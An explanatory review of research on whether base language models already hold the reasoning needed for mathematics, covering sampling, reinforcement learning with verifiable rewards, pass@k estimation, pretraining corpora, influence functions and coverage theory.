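# Does a base language model already contain the reasoning needed for mathematics?

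## Base models, training stages and the question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions or rewarded for correct answers. It often fails at mathematics problems when asked in the ordinary way, but a little further training, or just a different way of getting answers from it, can raise its score sharply. Researchers disagree about whether these changes give the model an ability to reason or whether it already had most of that ability and seldom used it.

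Suppose two-thirds of the students at a school take music, and 834 students take music. The school then has 1,251 students. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) prints two replies to this problem from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. One reply is five tokens long and gives 1,002. The other runs to 335 tokens, restates the problem, works through the fraction and gets the right answer. The researchers fixed the opening of each reply ("Answer" in one, "Okay" in the other), so the pair is a deliberate demonstration. The model's answers also vary when the opening is not fixed. On a standard set of such word problems, a single free sample from Olmo-3-7B is correct 45.1% of the time, while 16 samples include at least one correct answer 97.4% of the time.

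The later success shows at least that the model's weights can produce a correct answer to the problem. It does not show whether the model reasoned, remembered the problem or guessed. A user who asks only once will still usually get a wrong answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. At every position in a text, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), gives the objective as maximising the sum, over all training documents, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each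 document. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the document's tokens, each conditional on the earlier ones. The objective doesn't include correctness, so a sound solution becomes probable only to the extent that similar text tended to follow similar questions in the training data.

To get an answer, a program gives the model the question, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, one question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so low temperatures favour the most probable token. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 91% and 9% at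 temperature 0.6. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6 and draw only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

Each token the model draws becomes part of the text used to predict the next one, so an early token can commit the whole reply to one approach. A bare number is likely to follow "Answer", and the model has to produce it without any working. After "Okay", Olmo-3-7B tends to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before a final answer. Once the model has written that 834 is two-thirds of the total, it only has to predict the step that follows from that, which is much easier than predicting the answer directly.

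### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, selected mix of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens and includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions generated by other models, and 83% of these traces open with "Okay".

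Developers usually release a "base model" after mid-training, which complicates the question because the model may have been trained on a great deal of explicit reasoning before what developers call post-training. Some explicit reasoning gets into the training data even without a deliberate mid-training mix. DeepSeek's developers say they used only web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but they noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

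Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In demonstration training (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model still predicts the next token, but it trains on questions paired with answers worth imitating. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead learns from its own attempts.

In rough outline, an RLVR update begins with the model writing a group of solutions to one question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A program then scores each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, written for general readers, describes the score as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (DeepSeek's version also divides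 by the spread of the group's scores and adds a reward for formatting the answer properly.) The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens of above-average solutions become more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely. If correctness is the only reward and all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the question contributes nothing to that update, so RLVR needs the model to find some correct solutions unaided.

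### Scores and benchmarks

Two measures recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which researchers usually estimate from somewhat more than k samples. Pass@k comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. Both measures normally check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success, and getting at least one lucky guess becomes more likely as k grows.

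Most of the numbers come from three benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set. MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection drawn from high-school competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in scores are not very reliable. For example, Olmo-3-7B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 is 12.0%, with a standard deviation of 5 points from one round of sampling to the next.

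Frontier models have largely solved all three benchmarks. Even small post-trained models are close to the ceiling on MATH-500, where Wang and colleagues measured 96.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think and 96.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on. Researchers now use the benchmarks mainly to study small open base models, which still fail often enough for a change to be visible. Anyone can examine these models' weights, and sometimes their training data.

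### Four causes of a wrong answer

A benchmark records whether an answer is right or wrong, but not why. In another problem that Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B, the model had to square 3.6 and round the result up to 13, then round 3.6 up to 4 and subtract its square, 16. The correct answer is −3. Special brackets in the problem mean "round up".

A model might get this wrong because it lacks a fact or technique. If nothing in its training explained the brackets, drawing more samples will help only by luck.

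A base model might also be able to do each step but fail to combine them. For example, it might round correctly in one exercise and square correctly in another, but make mistakes when a problem needs both in the right order. Yang describes a similar failure with plain facts. A model trained on some sentences linking A to B and others linking B to C may learn both links but not the link from A to C.

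A third possibility is that the model can produce a correct solution but is unlikely to. This seems to be what happened here. Olmo-3-7B got all four replies wrong on its own, but got all four right when the researchers set the first two tokens. Two tokens of that kind can hardly have taught it what the brackets mean.

The last cause, which has little to do with mathematics, is that grading programs look for the final answer in a set place and count anything they can't extract as wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, gave no extractable answer in 94% of its replies to MATH-500 under one prompt and scored 0.5%. With four worked examples before each question, it scored 18.7%. Formatting may not explain all of that gain, because the examples could have helped in other ways. Replies can also be cut off by a length limit, as 12% of Olmo-3-7B's unaided replies on MATH-500 were at 31,744 tokens.

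These causes have different remedies. If the model lacks a technique, the remedy is teaching, which means training that gives it a new ability. If the model can produce a solution but is unlikely to, the remedy is elicitation, which uses prompting, sampling or light training to bring out an ability the model already has. If the model knows the parts of a solution but does not combine them, a researcher could describe training it to do so as either teaching or elicitation.

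### Where the dispute came from

The argument began with chatbots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. People then compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial systems, and judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as that of Google's Bard or better in 58%. The researchers took this as support for what they named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users.

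That is decent evidence about chat but weak evidence about mathematics, because the test prompts came from Reddit and the researchers themselves, and people judged the replies by preference. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the experiments mainly tested conversational style, which needs mostly cosmetic changes, and left the question of reasoning open. The hypothesis also lacked definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), this vagueness let critics read the hypothesis as predicting that performance should level off after very little training, a stronger claim than its supporters need to accept.

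DeepSeek-R1 moved the argument to mathematics in January 2025. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on demonstrations, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Its replies grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Its use of the word "wait" jumped at one point in training. They printed a reply in which an intermediate version stops halfway through an equation, writes that it is having an "aha moment" and starts over. They described this kind of reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning without anyone explicitly teaching it.

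Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in the base model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Finding reflection in the base model is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, but it doesn't explain R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME. DeepSeek gives the base model part of the credit, writing in its revised paper that heavy exposure to mathematics and code in pretraining lets the model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen the good ones.

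Two main positions have formed since. One is that RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, moving probability toward solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models over many samples per problem and concluded that the trained models' reasoning stays within what the base models can already do. Yang goes further and argues that pretraining limits what any kind of post-training can achieve. Yang's main evidence is a strong reasoning model made with only 1,000 worked solutions, but the starting model had already been through instruction training, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone contributed. Yue and colleagues don't go as far as Yang, because they find that training on a stronger model's solutions can add reasoning patterns the base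 model lacked.

Others argue that reinforcement learning can also expand what a model solves, given the right starting point and enough training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning only sharpened existing ability when it followed demonstration training, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to pretraining checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs mainly elicit existing ability, while sustained runs can add modest improvements in reasoning. The question was still open in November 2026, when *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account whose own test favoured sharpening, noted that it had not tried the longer and more varied training recipes behind the stronger claims of expansion.

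The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what "cannot solve" means. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, traces many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suited the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as solving at least one problem that the base model would never solve in any number of attempts. When the task is to write a single answer, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible string some probability, however tiny. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore use a practical number of attempts per problem, such as 128 or 1,024, but a problem that counts as unsolvable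 at 128 attempts may be solvable at 1,024.

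## What mathematical text in pretraining teaches

What a model can learn about mathematics in pretraining depends on how people write mathematics down. A page that gives a problem and then its answer trains the model to give the answer without intermediate steps. A worked solution trains it to predict each line from the lines before. In a forum thread where one person posts a wrong attempt and another corrects it, a model that can detect the mistake will predict the correction better than one that can't. Large corpora contain all three kinds of text, so it is hard to tell which of them a given ability came from.

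### What is in the corpus

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives this breakdown of the 5.93 trillion tokens used in pretraining, before mid-training begins:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
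| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The mathematical web pages and LaTeX papers make up only 3.4% of the mix, but that is about 200 billion tokens. The developers had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so they repeated these pages about four and a half times on average. They saved question-and-answer data for mid-training, partly because it has an outsized effect on benchmark scores.

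Much of the mathematics on the web is people helping each other with problems. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) extracted 133 billion tokens of mathematical text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is less than 1% mathematics. The most common site in the corpus is mathhelpforum.com, with 8.5 million of the 101 million documents. Other question-and-answer sites and teaching sites follow, along with MathOverflow, where research mathematicians discuss their work. Proofs also come from more specialised collections such as ProofPile, which has 8.3 billion tokens from research papers, textbooks, the website ProofWiki and libraries of formal mathematics. Code is much more plentiful. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) got 428 billion tokens just from web pages that contain code.

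The way developers process these pages matters too, because older extraction tools often deleted or garbled the equations. Mahabadi and colleagues used a text-based browser that preserves them, then had a language model clean up the pages and put every formula into one notation. To test the result, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for another 300 billion tokens, varying which mathematical corpus supplied 30% of the mix. The model scored 44.2% on MATH with their corpus, against 34.6% with FineMath and 31.6% with the web part of MegaMath, two older corpora. On the easier GSM8K, the three scores were within two points of each other. Since the rest of the recipe stayed the same, the choice of text must explain most of the ten-point gap on MATH. The equations may not account for all of that effect, though, because the new corpus also kept more code and the cleaning model corrected typos.

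Recent pretraining mixes contain a lot of text written by other models. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a synthetic collection for science and reasoning supplies 5.9% of the first training phase, or about 1.35 trillion tokens counting repeats. The paper also reports that adding instruction-style data to pretraining strengthened the base model's chain of thought. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a mathematics model trained on 236 billion tokens, including a substantial proportion of explicit reasoning traces meant to give post-training a better start. About 40% of its web data is synthetic rewrites. In pretraining experiments for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), mathematical web pages, augmented versions of those pages and synthetic solutions all raised scores on mathematics benchmarks.

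A strong score from a 2026 base model is therefore weaker evidence about what human-written text can teach than the same score from a 2021 model. Both the wording and the content of synthetic traces can matter, because editing the traces can create a token cue.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

An early attempt to connect mathematical ability to the pretraining corpus had a discouraging result. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first factor occurred in the Pile. They reasoned that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 as on 24, but GPT-J-6B's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

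With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth, even though the less frequent numbers also occurred millions of times. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gap nearly vanished when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

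This is a correlation, and frequent numbers may be easier to work with. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. How a model's vocabulary splits numbers into tokens also affects arithmetic, according to Singh and Strouse (2024), as summarised in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026). Razeghi and colleagues also asked for the product directly, so the model could not work through easier intermediate steps.

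Later work suggests that frequency matters more for facts than for reasoning. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired related phrases from questions and answers, counted how often each pair occurred together in the Pile, and checked whether the counts predicted the probabilities that the Pythia models gave to the answers. The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, and it grew stronger in larger models only for those questions. They concluded that larger models improve at reasoning mainly by generalising. The evidence for this is thin in mathematics, because the Pythia models scored under 5% on GSM8K. For part of the analysis, the researchers therefore had to measure how closely the models' written reasoning resembled the reference solutions instead of counting correct answers.

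### Tracing answers back to documents

Counting words shows which texts resemble a problem, but not which ones changed the model. Researchers could measure a document's contribution directly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two models. Doing this for millions of documents is impractical, so they estimate the effect of removing a document with an influence function.

The calculation starts from the finished model. A document's gradient gives the direction in which training on that document pushes the weights. The estimate corrects this push for the curvature of the training loss, because the same push moves the weights further in some directions than in others. It then works out how much the resulting shift in the weights would change the probability of a particular answer. In symbols, the influence of a document is

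−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (the Hessian), and ∇f is the gradient of the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer. A positive score then means that the document made the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so in practice researchers approximate it.

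*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. Ranking a whole corpus for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

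For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. Missing data can't fully explain the difference, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500.

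The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) and a textbook-style exercise on the same formula. Such documents were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from the way the models formatted their steps.

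Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedures from many documents instead of looking up answers. This is compatible with the finding about number frequency, because a model could learn a procedure from thousands of documents and still carry it out more reliably with familiar numbers. Ruis and colleagues say they are not claiming that reasoning is independent of pretraining statistics. The tests also differed, since their models wrote out their steps while GPT-J had to give the product immediately.

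The sample may have missed rare but influential documents. The calculation covered only some of the network's weights and treated its attention mechanism as fixed. The document gradients came from the base models, but the answers came from versions that had already been through demonstration training. The results therefore concern what pretraining contributed to those answers, and don't show that the base models would have written them unaided.

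### Do influence scores find the right text?

Researchers have since checked influence scores, which are estimates, in other settings. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary keyword search was better than the paper's influence method at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when the model was trained for one more step on a retrieved passage, passages from the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer more than passages from keyword search did. Text can evidently help a model recall a fact without stating it, for example by making a name or a type of answer more familiar.

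In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that supported a fact or illustrated a point of grammar, trained a new model without them to confirm that it lacked the knowledge, and then tested whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the rest mentioned only one. The models were small, and the tests did not cover mathematics.

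This weakens one part of the argument from Ruis and colleagues. If the most influential text for a fact often doesn't state the fact, the model may still have learned from an answer that is missing from the top 500 documents. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both sets of rankings. Such rankings also have a practical limit, because the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next (*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026).

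Deleting text and retraining gives more direct evidence, at least for toy models. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained a 152-million-parameter model from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came as worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. In training, the model saw single operations and problems that multiply and then add. The test problems instead add and then multiply, for instance taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The model learned to solve all 200 test problems, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

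The researchers then returned to a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued training from it, each time with one kind of arithmetic text removed. When they removed a random selection of text instead, the model solved 148. Without worked examples it fell to zero, and without isolated facts it solved 126. Removing code (139) or descriptions in words (about 144) made little difference.

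The collapse to zero is hard to interpret because the worked examples were the only text in the same format as the test. Removing them may have taken away the model's knowledge of how to lay out an answer along with its ability to combine operations. The small effect of removing code is also weaker evidence against Ruis and colleagues than it may seem. Their code documents came from a huge natural corpus, while the code removed here reworded lessons available in three other forms. In a separate experiment with an 86-million-parameter model, pretraining on code before any arithmetic did help. After the same amount of arithmetic training, the model that started on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, compared with 26 for one that started on web text.

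### Learning from problems nobody wrote

Synthetic data can also ensure that a model has not memorised its test problems. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on grade-school word problems generated by a program. Each problem defines quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of bags in each classroom, and asks for one of them. Some of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. The researchers did all arithmetic modulo 23 so that large numbers would not make the problems harder.

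The models solved nearly all new problems of the lengths they had trained on and most problems that needed more steps. There were far too many possible solution structures for a small model to store. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. Before a model wrote the first step of its solution, probes could usually identify which quantities the solution would need. So next-token prediction can produce something like planning, given enough clean examples of step-by-step solutions.

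A companion paper, *Part 2.2*, added mistakes to the training text, each followed immediately by a correction. Models pretrained on this text became more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. A model pretrained without the corrections did not get the same benefit from a light form of fine-tuning on them. At least in this setting, the timing of the data mattered as well as its content.

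These experiments show what a small network can learn, but not what a large one learns from the web, where worked solutions are rarer, messier and sometimes wrong. However, some evidence suggests that training on abstract material can help with tasks in other formats. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preliminary training phase on abstract procedural data improved scores on two commonsense benchmarks.

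### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues found "wait" and "aha" in DeepSeek's base model, but studying a finished model can't reveal when such behaviour first appeared. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) at Essential AI looked for it at successive points in pretraining. They planted errors in chains of thought and had partly trained models continue from there. A model could reach the right answer only by recovering from the error. They used the model's own earlier mistakes as well as errors from other sources, and often added the word "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider.

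The ability to recover from mistakes appeared early in pretraining and improved as it continued. A version of OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens showed some self-correction on all six tests that used the model's own mistakes, and these tests covered more than mathematics. That version had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only source of the ability.

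The test makes recovery easier, though, because the researchers guaranteed that there was an error to find, and "Wait" strongly hints that something is wrong. A model that recovers under these conditions may still almost never check its work unprompted. It can also reach the right answer by ignoring the faulty reasoning and starting over. The researchers also didn't change the corpus, so their results can't show which text taught the models to recover.

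### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

The best causal evidence about such habits comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size on this game with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%.

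The researchers used another language model to count four behaviours in the two models' attempts:

- verification, such as checking whether a result equals 46
- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, such as trying to make 21 first
- backward chaining, or working from the target, as in noticing that 46 − 25 leaves 21

Qwen already showed more of these behaviours than Llama before the training, particularly verification and backtracking. That would explain their different results, because reinforcement learning has little to strengthen if a model hardly ever checks or backtracks. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers tried giving Llama the behaviours.

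The researchers first trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions that used these reasoning behaviors, especially backtracking. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had under the same reinforcement learning. This worked even when the example solutions ended in wrong answers. Examples with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, did not help, so longer answers alone were not enough.

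They then altered the text that Llama trained on before reinforcement learning. The four behaviours were rare even in a web corpus devoted to mathematics. The researchers selected documents that contained them and had a language model rewrite these as questions, thoughts and answers. They also prepared a comparison set in the same format with the behaviours kept to a minimum. Each set had only about 8 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's progress under reinforcement learning after continued pretraining on the behaviour-rich set, but improved much less after continued pretraining on the comparison set.

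This is good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, since the two sets shared a format. But the experiment covered only two models, each with 3 billion parameters, and one game, which uses simple arithmetic and rewards trial and error. It also can't confirm why Qwen already had the habits, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data. And it altered a short additional stage of training on a finished base model, so it doesn't show how much of this text a model would need during ordinary pretraining.

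*OctoThinker* (2025), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, extended the comparison from a single game to mathematics in general. They also found that Llama responded poorly to reinforcement learning, and tried to fix this with much heavier mid-training. Their Llama models trained on 200 billion tokens of a mathematics-rich mix at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more as the learning rate fell. For this second stage, they made separate versions that emphasised short reasoning, long reasoning or a combination. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

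The choice of text also mattered here. A refined web corpus, MegaMath-Web-Pro, improved both the base model and the results of later reinforcement learning, but the highest-rated part of FineMath did not. Adding question-and-answer data with long chains of thought helped further, although it also made replies wordier and reinforcement learning less stable. The 220 billion tokens in this recipe gave Llama mathematical knowledge, answer formats and reasoning habits at once, so we can't tell from the final scores how much each contributed.

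## How much probability the base model gives to correct solutions

Worked solutions in the training text make correct solutions more probable, but a base model may still give correct solutions too little probability for one to appear on the first try. Researchers call the total probability a model gives to correct replies its coverage. They estimate coverage by sampling, because a model can write far too many different replies for anyone to add up their probabilities.

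### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one sampled reply to a problem is correct. Each reply is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so all k replies are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct reply is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p that a sampled answer is correct is 0.01, then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, is 1% at k = 1, about 50% at k = 69 and about 92% at k = 256. The same model can therefore seem unable to solve a problem when sampled once but be very likely to produce a correct answer in 256 samples, which is useful only if someone can recognise it.

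Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples and count the correct ones, c. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, points out that putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives too low a result on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so pass@2 is really 75%, and we draw two samples to estimate it. A quarter of the time both samples fail and the estimate is 0%. Half the time exactly one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and in the remaining quarter both succeed and it is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

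The Codex developers used this estimator instead:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct reply. Each group of k samples is a fair set of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. In the two-sample example it gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to 75% when weighted by their probabilities.

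The estimate can still be noisy when k is close to n, because a single correct sample can decide whether a problem counts as solved. If exactly one of 256 samples is correct, the estimator gives k/256, which is 25% at k = 64 and 100% at k = 256.

Researchers score a whole benchmark by computing pass@k for each problem and then averaging the results, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Averaging p first and then applying the formula gives too high a score whenever some problems are harder than others. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model's pass@1 is 53% and the second's is 13%. But at k = 20 the second model leads by 84% to 67%, because the first almost never solves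 its hardest problem. Applying the formula to the first model's average of 53% would give nearly 100% instead of 67%.

Pass@k at a single value of k can be misleading, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore draws 256 samples per problem and reports pass@k at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### The Llama-2 result

An early and often-quoted measurement of this kind used Llama-2 7B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2023. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 256 replies per problem at temperature 0.7. At least one reply was correct for 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, compared with 49.5% and 7.9% for a single reply. They concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability and that its main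 problem was "instability", meaning it couldn't produce correct answers consistently.

But Li and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on about 7,500 questions with worked solutions before sampling from it, so it was not a pure base model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the original base model, given one answer per question, scored only 14.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on MATH. The prompts and test sets differed somewhat, but most of the gap on GSM8K probably came from the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues defended their choice by citing earlier work that said fine-tuning doesn't add capabilities, but this assumes part of what we want to know.

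Better evidence comes from adding more fine-tuning data. With 960,000 synthetic questions for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, the single-reply scores rose to 82.6% and 40.6%, while the 256-sample scores changed much less. So the extra data mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but we can't infer from this what the first 7,500 examples did.

The MATH scores also show that p can vary widely between problems. The model left 28% of the problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each. If p had equalled its average of 7.9% on every problem, that many attempts would have solved essentially all of them, so p must have been far below the average on many problems.

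One reason for a low p is that the chance of an error grows with the length of the solution, so a model can have a low p on a long problem even if it usually gets each step right. Li and colleagues modelled the probability of a correct answer as step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps. On GSM8K, they estimated step accuracy at 78.9% after fine-tuning on 7,500 examples and 94.2% after 960,000. By their formula, accuracy on a five-step problem would rise from about 31% to 74%. The formula is crude, and a curve fitted to the shorter problems overestimated accuracy on the longer ones.

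Li and colleagues also compared the 256-sample scores with GPT-4's, which were 92.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH. This comparison favors Llama-2, because GPT-4 gave one answer per problem, while Llama-2 got credit if any of its 256 answers matched the answer key.

### The coverage profile

Pass@k measures coverage after training, and a separate question is why next-token prediction should produce good coverage at all, since it never rewards a correct answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied this mathematically. They compare the model with the distribution that produced its training data. The data distribution gives some probability to each response y to a prompt x, and the model gives that response a probability of its own. Their coverage profile is

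Cov(N) = Pr[ P_data(y | x) / P_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the data distribution. In words, it is the chance that a response from the data is at least N times less likely under the model. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. If the data distribution gives a solution a probability of 20% and the model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 200. That solution counts as missed at N = 100 but not at N = 256.

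In best-of-N selection, a program draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, with correct answers scoring higher, best-of-N succeeds exactly when at least one reply is correct, so its success rate is pass@N.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. To see why it is sufficient, suppose every solution to a problem in the data distribution is correct, and the model gives each one more than 1/N of its probability in the data. The model's total probability of a correct solution, p, is then more than 1/N. By the pass@k formula, N attempts include a correct solution at least 63% of the time, and 3N attempts about 95% of the time.

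The condition is necessary in the worst case, where these are the only correct solutions. If the model gives each one far less than 1/N times that solution's probability in the data, then p is far below 1/N, and N attempts will usually all fail. A real model might still succeed by generating a correct solution that the data distribution would never produce.

None of this helps if the data distribution also lacks correct solutions. Chen and colleagues assume that the data distribution gives correct responses a reasonable probability, such as 10%. For mathematics, that probability depends on whether the training text contains enough worked solutions to similar problems.

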